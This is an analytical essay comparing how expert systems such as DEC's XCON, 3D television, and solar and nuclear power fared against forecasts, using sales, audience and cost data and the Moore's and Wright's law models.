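Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker, let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers from about 400 components. A typical system had about 90. Orders often left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together, so "technical editors" checked them. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this check with conventional programs. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program R1 went into regular use in January 1980. DEC renamed it XCON, for "expert configurator".

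*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the rules accumulated. The first version had about 250 rules, took three months of one person's time, and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He then gave it harder orders and discussed the results with DEC's specialists, and each conversation produced several new rules. Five months later there were about 750, so the special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. For two parts of the job, the specialists insisted that they had told him everything, but they had left things out.

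In late 1979 six specialists checked the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. In everyday use from May to December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes were divided fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, order-entry mistakes and false alarms. The first three were the program's own faults, so it probably got about a quarter of orders wrong, while people at DEC had expected it to get at least 90% right. The 50 test orders had been too few to expose the rarer cases.

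XCON did improve. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to be saving DEC $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from around 1988, gave the same savings figure without attribution.

The rival figure of $40 million is harder to trace. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a much later blog post, gives it for 1986. The post also has XCON processing 80,000 orders a year, where the lecture page has 80,000 in total. At 80,000 orders a year, a saving of $40 million is $500 an order. If 80,000 is the total, the yearly average is about 12,000, and a saving of $25 million is about $2,000 an order. The two savings figures may cover different things, since *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), which looks back on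 a decade of the work, describes a whole group of configuration programs. The lower figure is safer to use because it appeared in print at the time, but it is still an unexplained estimate, and nothing shows whether it subtracts the cost of running XCON.

### Three thousand rule changes a year

XCON's growth can be pieced together from McDermott's account and two later papers. *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by DEC's Stephen Polit, gives the 1984 figure, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, gives the last figure.

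| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Soloway and colleagues added that about half the rules changed every year, which is about 3,100 changes, or 12 every working day. They still found XCON's performance satisfactory, but the system was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in RIME, a new language designed to make upkeep easier.

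The difficulty grows faster than the number of rules because a new rule can interfere with old ones. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules, which is about 361,000 pairs for 850 rules and 19.2 million for 6,200. A sevenfold increase in rules therefore brings a 53-fold increase in pairs that might conflict. Most pairs never conflict, since McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but someone still has to know which pairs might.

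Accounts differ on how soon this became a problem. McDermott wrote in 1981 that adding knowledge was straightforward once he had got it out of the specialists. But a reader who had helped move XCON into DEC described regular endless loops caused by new rules, in a comment on *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections on Software Memories. He wrote that the programmers eventually made the rules depend on a counter that forced them to run in a fixed order, which gave up much of what the method had promised. This is one man's memory from decades later, but the 1987 paper leaves little doubt that the problem did eventually arise.

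The changes arose because DEC kept introducing new components, each of which could alter which parts fitted together. AT&T had the same problem with its telephone equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cited a DEC estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and found that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast.

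A shortage of skilled labour therefore held expert systems back more than computing time did. In 1980 the average order took about 15 minutes of a VAX's time, and a partly finished new interpreter was expected to cut that to about a minute and a half. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system and warned that a system left without updates would soon be obsolete. DEC's trainees took a fourteen-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship, and its departments competed for the few experienced AI researchers available.

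In 1980 DEC assigned five people to maintain and extend the rules, or one for every 170 rules at the end of that year. At the same ratio, the 1987 version would have needed about 36 people, though this is only a rough guide because actual staffing may have been quite different. An expert system improved only when somebody wrote another rule, and the wages of the people who could do that did not fall by half every two years as the price of computing did. A network like the ones that read handwriting could use cheaper computers to learn from more examples.

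Better tools might have made each of those people more productive, and some did. McDermott's 1980 rewrite removed a third of the rules in four months of labour. AT&T's system caught many contradictions automatically and stored product knowledge in a form that engineers could largely read. But by 1990 nobody had published a measurement of how fast this productivity was rising, so there was no reason to expect it to keep up with the growth in rules.

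### What the market showed in January 1990

According to Time, IBM had 50 expert systems running around 1988 and expected the number to double each year for the next few years, while the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Some systems earned money directly. *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* (Sviokla, 1989) examines MUDMAN, which advised on mud, the fluid that circulates through an oil well during drilling. A bad mixture can jam the drill pipe or cause a blowout, on rigs that can cost up to $500,000 a day to run. The supplier, NL Baroid, charged customers about $350 a day for MUDMAN, the same as for a human mud engineer.

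But most systems were modest. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses for the directorate that ran the government's computing research programme, and found that the projects in operation were relatively simple.

*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, from the January 1990 issue of Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, is the most useful record of the market. The newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, included a table comparing the previous year's forecasts with his estimates of what had happened. The table counts tools, the software packages companies used to build their own expert systems.

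| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Estimate for 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | about 4,500 |
| For mainframes | 175 | 400 | about 237 |
| Written in Lisp | 900 | 1,100 | about 970 |
| Specialised for one kind of problem | 100 | 200 | more than 200 |

A fifth type, cheap tools for personal computers, also fell short of Harmon's forecast of 70,000 sales. The market leader, VP-Expert, sold about 30,000 copies in 1989, the great majority of the total. Income from these tools fell from $11 million to $6.5 million.

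Four of the five forecasts had therefore been too high, two of them by a wide margin. Yet when Harmon graded his eleven general predictions for 1989, he counted eight as right, one as mostly right and two as wrong. For instance, he had predicted that the overall market would grow slowly, and he marked that as correct while noting that it had grown a little faster than expected. Predictions this vague can be counted as correct after almost any result, so the unit forecasts were a better test.

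Harmon then predicted that tool vendors' product income would grow by 35% in 1990, though his own table put the growth in 1989 at 19%. He expected mainframe sales to reach 400, the number he had forecast for 1989, and declared that "the AI winter is over". He argued that companies that had settled on a mainframe tool were buying the PC version first, to learn on, and would buy the rest when they were ready to install finished systems. This was plausible and could not be checked for another year. But he already knew that vendors who had readily shared their figures in earlier years were now reluctant to do so, partly, he thought, because 1989 had gone worse than they expected.

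The sales figures are also a poor measure of use. Schools bought a large portion of the VP-Expert copies sold, and Harmon thought that educational institutions and people experimenting accounted for most sales of small tools. A classroom copy counted the same as one used to run a factory, and nobody knew how many of these buyers would ever depend on an expert system.

### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

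The hardware business collapsed first. Lisp machines were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, sold mainly by Symbolics and Texas Instruments. As ordinary workstations got faster, companies had less reason to buy a special machine. Harmon estimated that Lisp machines still made up about 20% of the hardware in use for expert systems in 1989, but companies had bought most of them earlier, and he expected their use to decline steadily. Symbolics was already turning from hardware to software, and it went bankrupt in 1993.

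Falling computer prices caused the collapse, although the same trend helped neural networks. Cheaper computers made expert systems cheaper to run, but their rules were as expensive to write as before. A manager judging the technology's prospects would have done better to watch the cost of writing rules than the price of hardware.

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers specialised for logical reasoning. Publicity about the project helped push American companies into expert systems. The project produced research machines, but they did not succeed commercially because general-purpose processors improved faster.

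### What became of the early systems

The best evidence on what happened next came out five years after the checkpoint. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up by telephone on many of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, a loss of about 20% a year. Gill also recalled a $4 billion market forecast that had turned out about ten times too high.

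Gill found that the main causes of abandonment were managerial, and that most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, also stressed users' attitudes and the choice of specialists.

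This only partly contradicts the upkeep explanation, because two of Gill's four causes are themselves upkeep problems. A company that loses its developers loses the people who knew which rules might conflict, and a failed move to maintenance means nobody took over the work. The other two causes are not about upkeep. A system that its users rejected would have failed even with free maintenance, so upkeep cannot explain every failure.

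XCON fits the upkeep explanation poorly, because it had one of the heaviest maintenance burdens anywhere and was still running after a decade. Survival seems to have depended on the burden relative to the benefit. Savings of $25 million a year could pay for dozens of knowledge engineers, whereas a small system that saved a few thousand dollars might depend on a single enthusiast and stop running when that person changed jobs.

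Companies were probably more likely to get their successes into a catalogue than their failures, so one-third is probably an overestimate of survival. The people interviewed by telephone may also have preferred to blame management rather than their own program. Many ordinary business programs also disappear within five years, and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how bad a 20% yearly loss was.

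### Tax programs and business rules

Some descendants of expert systems did well, usually under another name. Harmon praised a tax program called Ask Dan, renamed Tax Cut, which listed at $79.95 and was sold with little mention that it was an expert system. He wrote that nobody wanted to buy a tax program simply because it was one, and predicted that the term "expert systems" was about to disappear. Neuron Data, which sold rule-based tools, ended up at Fair Isaac, best known for credit scores, and "rules engines" became an ordinary part of business software. At AT&T, the up-front processing of an order for one product had taken between seven and fourteen days and came to require only the push of a button.

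Tax rules change every year, just as DEC's components did, so if upkeep alone were enough to make software fail, tax software would have failed too. But the government publishes tax rules in writing, which removes most of the interviewing, and one team can sell its work to many customers. The limiting input was equally expensive in both cases, but DEC's rules were useful only to DEC, so no other customers shared the expense.

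### The readings for 1990

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Missing |
| Limiting input | Unfavourable |
| Parity gap | Favourable |
| Paid niche | Favourable |
| Repeat use | Missing |
| Reach | Unfavourable |
| Attention | Favourable |

Expert systems had closed the parity gap on narrow tasks. XCON did the technical editors' job at least as well as they did, and customers paid as much for MUDMAN as for an engineer. Expert systems also had a paid niche as clear as that of the banks' cheque readers in 1998, since customers bought MUDMAN and other companies paid for their own systems. These two indicators therefore did not distinguish a delayed success from a dead end.

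Evidence of steady improvement is missing because nobody had published costs or error rates over time, and the number of rules in a program measures effort rather than results. Evidence of repeat use is also missing. XCON had been in continuous service for ten years, but we can't infer much about thousands of other systems from one celebrated example, and nobody had yet counted how many companies had stopped using theirs.

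Expert systems did poorly on reach because the rules for one task were nearly useless for the next. DEC's salespeople, for example, needed a separate program, XSEL, with its own rules and newly trained maintainers. General-purpose tools saved some of the programming, and the same interpreter worked for oil wells, taxes and computers, which is reach of a kind. But the expensive part was supplying the knowledge, and that had to be done again for each task.

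Of the signals, attention has the least certain reading. Big companies and the trade press still forecast growth in 1990, though vendors had been failing for three years. But at a panel discussion in 1984, in the middle of the commercial boom, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) had already described a deep unease among experienced researchers (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*).

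The one strong warning in print was about the upkeep of XCON. Soloway and colleagues published it in 1987, at a conference that AI specialists attended, three years before Harmon announced the end of the AI winter. Anyone assessing expert systems in 1985 would have had only Polit's remark that maintenance was probably the largest cost.

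## 3D television, 2010 to 2017: sales without use

The evidence on use is much better for 3D television than for expert-system tools. In 1990 nobody had counted how many buyers of those tools kept using them, whereas broadcasters routinely measure their audiences. By the end of 2012, the checkpoint for this case, anyone could compare the number of 3D sets people had bought with the number of people watching in 3D.

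The first 3D feature film came out in 1922, and studios tried 3D again in the 1950s and 1980s. The 3D television boom followed *Avatar*, a 3D film released in December 2009 that took $2.8 billion at the box office. The big manufacturers launched 3D sets in 2010, and 19 channels in 3D opened worldwide that year, according to figures from the research firm IHS in Forrester's *3D channel closures outpace launches* (2014).

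### Two pictures on one screen

A person's two eyes have slightly different views, and the brain uses the difference to judge distance. A 3D set therefore sends a separate picture to each eye. Soneira (2011), in *3D TV Display Technology Shoot-Out*, tested the two competing designs side by side. An active-shutter set shows the left and right pictures in turn, switching every 1/120 of a second, while electronic glasses darken one lens and then the other in step. A polarised set shows both pictures at once, one on the odd lines and one on the even lines. A film over the screen polarises the two sets of lines in opposite ways, and each lens of the glasses lets only one set through.

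Engineers fixed several of the complaints within about a year. All the 2010 sets used shutter glasses, and Soneira found their flicker annoying and tiring. The polarised sets that arrived in 2011 had no flicker, a picture two and a half times as bright, and glasses that cost less than a fifth as much. For the first time, Soneira enjoyed watching 3D at home, and he concluded that the technology had "finally come of age".

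Other complaints had nothing to do with the price or quality of components. Both designs dim the picture, because each eye gets either half the screen's lines or half its time, and only a brighter screen can make up the loss. A deeper problem is that the eyes turn inwards to aim at an object and also adjust their focus to its distance, and normally the two distances are the same. If a viewer sits 3 metres from the screen and an object seems to float 1.5 metres away, the eyes aim at 1.5 metres but must focus at 3. Opticians express such a mismatch in dioptres, the reciprocal of the distance in metres:

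1/1.5 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33 dioptres.

When people watch 3D television, their eyes focus on the screen but converge on objects that appear in front of or behind it. *Viewing 3D TV over two months produces no discernible effects on balance* (Read, Godfrey and colleagues, 2016) calls this mismatch the most obvious reason for the eyestrain and headaches that some viewers get, but adds that the causes remain unclear. The mismatch comes from showing depth on a flat screen, so cheaper chips do not reduce it. Producers can keep it small by limiting the depth, but this also weakens the 3D effect. One owner told the Associated Press that much of the time he could not notice the effect.

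The discomfort does not seem to have been dangerous. Read and colleagues gave 3D sets to 20 households and ordinary sets to eight others. After two months, they found no change in balance, coordination or eyesight that they could link to 3D, but a study of 116 people could have detected only fairly large effects.

The glasses remained a nuisance even when they were light and cheap. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, described in TV Technology's *3D Doesn’t Compel TV Purchase for 83 Percent of Americans*, people disliked them partly because they interfered with reading, email and other things people do in front of a television.

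### Shipments and forecasts

DisplaySearch, a firm that tracks the screen industry, counted 2.26 million 3D sets shipped in 2010, 24.14 million in 2011 and 41.45 million in 2012 (Advanced Television, *Global 3D TV sales up 72%*, 2013). In 2012, the share of flat-panel sets with 3D rose from 11% to 19%, while total television shipments fell 6% (Thayer, *Fewer U.S. Consumers Interested in Buying New TVs*, 2013).

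The 2012 total came out in March 2013, too late for the checkpoint, but the figures already published gave the same impression. American sales rose nearly 74% in the first quarter of 2012. DisplaySearch had forecast 91 million sets for 2014, as reported in Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011). According to the trade magazine TWICE, IHS expected 54.2 million in 2012, more than 100 million by 2014 and 159.2 million in 2015. IHS's 2012 forecast was about 30% too high by DisplaySearch's count.

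### Why people ended up with 3D sets

Manufacturers put 3D into their larger and better televisions, so people who wanted a big screen often got 3D as well. In *Who's watching?*, Nakashima (2012) reported for the Associated Press that IHS expected the number of 3D-capable sets in American homes to rise from 6.9 million to 19.3 million by the end of the year, mostly for this reason. An IHS analyst saw "very little direct consumer demand". A 42-inch 3D set cost about $900, some $200 more than a basic model, but the extra money also bought smoother motion and a better backlight, so the premium was not for 3D alone. Sales of a bundle show only that buyers thought the whole package was worth the money, and the same is true of phones and office software with built-in AI features.

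In a survey by the market researcher NPD, only 14% of people planning to buy a flat-panel TV called 3D a must-have, while 68% called it a nice feature that they might use in future (Digital TV News, *Despite Sales Growth, Consumer Engagement with 3D Remains Low*, 2012).

Another popular statistic is weaker evidence of low interest in 3D than it seems. The trade news site Strata-gee (2012) reported a J.D. Power survey in which 11% of recent buyers of high-definition sets said they had chosen theirs for its 3D, the least common of the listed reasons. But NPD found that only 11% of flat-panel sets sold in America in early 2012 had 3D. The survey result would have been about the same even if every buyer of a 3D set had chosen it for the 3D.

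### How many people watched

The British figures are the most useful because the BBC showed some of its biggest events in 3D alongside the ordinary broadcast, without charging extra. Digital TV Europe's *Olympics fail to win 3D viewers in the UK* (2012) gives the ratings agency BARB's audience figure for the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics and the research firm GfK's estimate that people in Britain had bought 1.3 million 3D sets by then. The other audience figures in the table come from Pocket-lint, TV Technology's *Viewers shun 3-D at London Olympics* and HuffPost UK's *London Olympics*. The last column divides the 3D audience by 1.3 million sets.

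| BBC broadcast, summer 2012 | Viewers in 3D | Total viewers | 3D viewers per 100 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon men's final | 30,000 | 17 million | 2.3 |
| Olympic opening ceremony | 113,000 | 27 million | 8.7 |
| Olympic men's 100m final | 66,000 | 20 million | 5.1 |
| Nightly 3D Olympic highlights, average | 10,460 | – | 0.8 |
| The same highlights, 5–7 August | 4,000 | – | 0.3 |

The last column overstates the share of homes watching in 3D, since some people watched together. The highlights aired at 11 p.m., which partly explains their tiny audience but not why it shrank during the Games. Pocket-lint noted that 3D viewing was growing, because the previous year's Wimbledon coverage had drawn only 18,000 viewers, but the number of 3D sets was probably growing faster than viewing.

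BBC staff later said that half of the 1.5 million homes with a 3D set watched the ceremony in 3D, as Burrell reported in *3D TV?* (2013). That would be 750,000 homes, more than six times BARB's count of 113,000 individual viewers. BARB's figure leaves out Eurosport, which also showed the ceremony in 3D, but Eurosport is unlikely to have reached the more than 600,000 homes needed to explain the gap. Somebody may have applied a fraction of Sky 3D's subscribers to all homes with a 3D set, since 113,000 is nearly half of the roughly 250,000 people who subscribed to that satellite channel, which customers had to activate by telephone. Even by the BBC's account, interest did not last, and fewer than 5% of potential viewers watched that Christmas's children's drama or the Queen's Speech in 3D.

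Nakashima reported that fewer than 115,000 American homes were tuned to 3D channels at any one time, or about one 3D set in sixty. The share of owners who ever watched could have been higher, since most televisions are off at any given moment. But the audience was too small for Nielsen, the main American ratings company, to measure what it was watching. Advertisers on ESPN's 3D channel had their advertisements repeated on ordinary channels to reach a measurable number of people.

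Surveys of owners suggested more 3D viewing than the channel audience did. In January 2013 the Consumer Electronics Association, a trade body, reported that 42% of owners watched at least five hours of 3D a week, including 9% who watched more than fifteen, according to ETCentric's *CEA Study Indicates U.S. Adoption of 3D TV on the Rise*. These answers imply an average of at least three hours a week per set. With 6.9 million sets, that is an average of about 120,000 showing 3D at any moment, and many more in the evening. Discs and games account for some of the gap between this and the channel audience, so both figures could be right, but people who answer surveys about their new television are probably keener than most owners.

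An IHS survey in August 2013, reported by Thayer, found that 22% of 3D TV owners had never used the 3D function. Only about 90 of the 1,000 people surveyed owned a 3D set, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 14% to 31%. The survey also found that 88% of smart TV owners had connected their sets to the internet, and about 11% of those used none of the apps. That leaves 78% of smart TV owners using apps, the same as the share of 3D TV owners who had tried 3D at least once. Whether people have ever used a feature is therefore a poor guide to its prospects, and only repeated measurements, like those for the Olympic highlights, show whether they go back to it.

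### The comparison with high definition

Bryan Burns, who ran ESPN's 3D business, argued in 2012 that high definition had also started slowly, and that it took five years before anyone knew who really had it. Nielsen figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Most homes have high-definition TVs, but few are watching HD programming* (2010) give him some support. In 2010, 56% of American homes had a high-definition set, but only 13% of cable viewing and 19% of broadcast viewing was in true high definition. Like owners of 3D sets, owners of high-definition sets rarely used the feature they had bought.

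Owners of high-definition and 3D sets had different reasons for not watching more in the new format, though. Owners of high-definition sets were short of programmes. Nielsen found that demand for high definition exceeded supply, Associated Press (2012) reported, and by May 2012 about 29% of prime-time broadcast viewing was in true high definition. Owners of 3D sets could watch the Olympic ceremony live in either 2D or 3D. The ceremony had about one viewer for every British home, so owners of the 1.3 million 3D sets would have accounted for roughly 1.3 million viewers, of whom about 9% chose 3D. That share is lower than high definition's share of ordinary American viewing two years earlier, even though the ceremony was the biggest 3D broadcast of the year and these homes already had the equipment.

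Sky's high-definition service launched in 2006, and by the end of 2008 about 8.4% of the company's customers subscribed to it. A year later 21% did, or almost 2.1 million, according to Digital TV News' *UK consumers switch on to HD*. Sky 3D launched in 2010, and two years later about 2.5% of Sky's roughly ten million customers subscribed. Once viewers had the right box, they also didn't have to do anything else to watch in high definition.

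### The closures

Television providers began cutting back on 3D before the checkpoint. AT&T dropped ESPN 3D from its television service in 2011 because demand was too low to justify the $10 a month it cost subscribers. In June 2012, the satellite company DirecTV limited its own 3D channel to special events.

Most of the other broadcasters soon cut back or ended their 3D services too. In March 2013 HBO's technology chief, Bob Zitter, told a trade show that "3D with glasses is dead", according to ABU's *Australia's Foxtel scraps 3D* (2013). In June ESPN announced that it would close its 3D channel because of "limited viewer adoption of 3D services to the home", according to Digital TV Europe's *ESPN to drop 3D channel* (2013). Some 75 million households could have received the channel. In July the BBC announced that it would take a three-year break from 3D once its trial ended later that year,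 and its head of 3D, Kim Shillinglaw, called 3D "quite a hassly experience in the home". The Nordic broadcaster Viasat closed its channel in January 2014, less than two years after launch, because of low viewer interest, according to Digital TV Europe's *Viasat closes 3D network citing low viewing figures* (2014). Sky (2015) moved its 3D programmes entirely to on-demand and presented the change as a convenience.

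The Australian broadcaster Foxtel, which closed its 3D channel in August 2013, instead blamed a "worldwide lack of 3D content production", according to Digital TV Europe's *Foxtel cites ‘worldwide lack of content’ for 3D channel closure* (2013). There was a real shortage, since every 3D camera position needed two cameras on a computerised rig and sometimes twice the crew. But when the BBC offered an Olympic final and a Wimbledon final in 3D, very few owners of 3D sets watched either that way. Among people uninterested in 3D television, the share who cited a lack of programmes as a reason fell from 21% to 14% in the year before NPD's 2012 survey.

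Manufacturers took longer to drop 3D. Vizio stopped including it in 2013 and Samsung in 2016. LG and Sony, the last big makers to offer it, stopped in 2017, according to the CNET article *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*.

### The readings for 2012

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Missing |
| Limiting input | Unfavourable |
| Parity gap | Unfavourable |
| Paid niche | Unfavourable |
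| Repeat use | Unfavourable |
| Reach | Favourable |
| Attention | Favourable |

Attention would have been the most misleading signal, since both leading research firms forecast around 100 million sets a year by 2014. Press coverage had already turned sceptical by then, so even attention was a mixed signal. Reach was favourable because the same sets and camera rigs worked for sport, drama, wildlife films and games, but 3D was not good enough at any of them to make most owners put on the glasses.

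Two of the unfavourable readings depend on choosing the right thing to measure. The limiting input was viewers' willingness to wear glasses, which 80% of consumers in NPD's survey considered a drawback. A judge who took it to be electronics would have called the reading favourable, because components were getting cheaper and better. On the parity gap, people who already owned a 3D set still preferred 2D, even though they could watch in 3D for nothing. Measured by price, however, the gap would have looked favourable. NPD found that 3D sets had become about a third cheaper in two years, or 18% a year, and at that rate a $900 set would match a $700 one in about 15 months if the cheaper set's price stayed fixed.

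The niche of paying viewers was small. American distributors did not charge separately for 3D channels, and the best evidence that viewers would pay for 3D was a small number of enthusiasts who bought 3D discs at about $27 each. There is no record of steady improvement because the sets had been on sale for less than three years.

Low repeat use was the clearest warning sign. In May 2012, NPD analyst Ben Arnold was already saying that the real measure of success was persuading owners to put on the glasses and watch. But low use is hard to interpret without knowing its cause. In 2010, more than 80% of what people watched on high-definition sets was still in standard definition, so someone relying on this measure alone might have dismissed high definition too.

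## Solar and nuclear power: two cost trends from the 1950s

Solar and nuclear power, unlike 3D television, have several decades of cost records. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use two years later, on the American satellite Vanguard I. Solar power is a delayed success, because it was too expensive for ordinary use for decades and then became one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Nuclear power is a stall, because it grew far less and cost far more than forecast, though it still supplies a substantial share of the world's electricity.

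Manufacturers price solar modules (finished panels, excluding wiring, frames and installation labour) per watt of power produced in full sunlight. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. After inflation, the price fell 2,330-fold, and since 1980 it has fallen about 10% a year. Meanwhile, electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive after inflation, with wide variation between plants. Coal, the established fuel that both competed with, cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890.

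In 1980, the checkpoint for this case, nuclear power was far ahead of solar. It generated around 8% of the world's electricity. All the solar panels installed by then had a combined capacity of about 8 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the output of one large reactor. The solar figure comes from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), a spreadsheet of yearly module prices and installed capacity since 1975.

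### Satellites, lighthouses and submarines

In the 1950s solar cells were too expensive for lighting houses, but satellite builders had few alternatives. Vanguard's battery-powered transmitter stopped working within three months of launch, while its solar-powered one worked until 1964. By the 1970s solar cells were also powering lighthouses, remote railway crossings and vaccine refrigerators, according to *Solar pv prices vs cumulative capacity*. The alternative in such places was a long, costly grid connection, so customers there would pay far more for solar electricity than people in towns would.

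Nuclear power had a niche too. The US Navy's submarine Nautilus, which first sailed on reactor power in 1955, could stay underwater far longer than any diesel submarine. The most common type of power-station reactor grew out of that naval work.

But solar power could expand from its niche in small steps. A lighthouse operator could buy a single panel, and each fall in price attracted customers in slightly less remote places. An electricity company had to order an entire reactor based on a forecast of its cost, which could be high enough to threaten the company.

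For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were consistently too low by a factor of about three, according to work by Mark Cooper that Farmer and Lafond cite. Unbiased forecasts would have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond suggest that expert opinion can be biased because experts share the same information, follow one another or have something to gain. A buyer who noticed the pattern could have improved on the experts' forecasts by tripling them.

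### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two simple rules describe how costs fall. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on time:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt),

where μ is the yearly rate of change and is negative when costs fall. For solar modules Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.10. Since e^(−0.10) is about 0.905, the price falls by 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years. The rule takes its name from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

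Wright's law, also called the experience curve, makes cost depend on how much manufacturers have produced so far:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω.

In 1936, Theodore Wright described a pattern in aircraft manufacturing in which each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω, where ω is negative. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate ω at −0.38 for solar modules in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Each doubling therefore cuts the price by about 23% (2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77), whether the doubling takes two years or ten.

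If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the two laws give the same forecast, with μ = ω × r. Solar fits this closely. Its values of r = 0.318 and ω = −0.38 give μ = −0.121, which matches the rate of price change measured directly over the same period. The price record alone therefore cannot show which law is at work.

If Moore's law describes the cause, a government can wait for solar panels to get cheaper, but if Wright's law does, buying panels now makes later ones cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal relationship. Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling prices may be a cause of growing production as well as a result of it.

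### Testing the laws on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast error, given earlier, comes from their random-walk model, in which

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each year's change starts from wherever the last one ended, so an unusually expensive year raises the expected cost in every later year. Fitting a conventional trend line assumes instead that costs will return to the line. Under this model, a forecaster therefore extends the trend from the latest cost.

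A longer record reduces the error only to a point. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term τ + τ²/m is 30 when the record has five yearly changes and about 13 when it has 33. It can't fall below 10 however long the record is, because future shocks remain unpredictable.

The 53 technologies in the back-test ranged from milk and beer to memory chips. Costs fell by about 1% a year for carbon black, a pigment, and by more than half a year for DNA sequencing. The faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress. Errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

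Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks spill over from one year to the next. The solar industry provides a recent example. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2023*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency, describes how a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, helped raise module prices in 2021. Polysilicon rose from about $28 a kilogram that year to almost $37 in 2022, then fell below $8 by December 2023 as new factories opened. To allow for such episodes, Farmer and Lafond added a term to the model:

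y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1).

Each shock v now recurs the following year at θ times its original size. θ was set at 0.63 because that value made the predicted errors match the observed ones. Direct estimates from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so this part of the model has weaker support than the rest.

With the adjustment, the spread of errors closely matched the model's prediction. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but over longer periods costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Forecasts improved as the records they were based on got longer, up to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as the formula implied. This suggests that most technologies had kept a fairly stable rate of improvement.

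Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies. They gave each forecast the true future level of production, which no real forecaster would know, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's. Stephan Alberth had found it vastly better in an earlier test. Lafond and colleagues point out that their comparison depends on how smoothly cumulative production grows. If yearly production grows by about 10% on average, with a typical deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of the cumulative total deviates by only about 2 points. Cumulative production then follows time so closely that knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

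Nuclear electricity is missing from both the back-test and the Wright's law test, so neither test can show how often production grows while costs rise, as happened with American reactors.

### A forecast for 2023, made from 2013

Farmer and Lafond's parameters are enough to forecast the solar module price ten years after their data ended. Starting from $0.82 with μ = −0.10, the central forecast for 2023 is

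$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $0.30 a watt, in 2013 dollars.

For the error band, the yearly shocks have a standard deviation K of 0.15, and the record has 33 yearly changes. An approximate formula for the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price is

K × √[(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] = 0.15 × √(1.90 × 13.0) ≈ 0.75.

The exact version gives 0.73. One standard deviation either way divides or multiplies $0.30 by about 2.1. The resulting band, $0.15 to $0.62, should contain the price about two times in three. The 95% band is $0.07 to $1.29.

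Mainstream modules sold in Europe averaged $0.261 in 2023, according to IRENA. US inflation since 2013 was about 30%, so that is about $0.20 in 2013 dollars. That is a third below the central forecast and well inside the narrower band.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different price series. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, and from 2010 it uses European benchmark prices, which were already lower than Farmer and Lafond's worldwide average. In Gapminder's copy of that series, the 2013 price is $0.73 in 2021 dollars, or about $0.63 in 2013 dollars. A forecast from that starting point gives $0.23, much closer to the result. The 2013 figure is imperfect because for most of that year the series tracks a type of thin-film panel. The choice of month also affects the gap, since by December 2023 overproduction had pushed the mainstream price down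 to $0.16, or about $0.12 in 2013 dollars, just below the narrower band.

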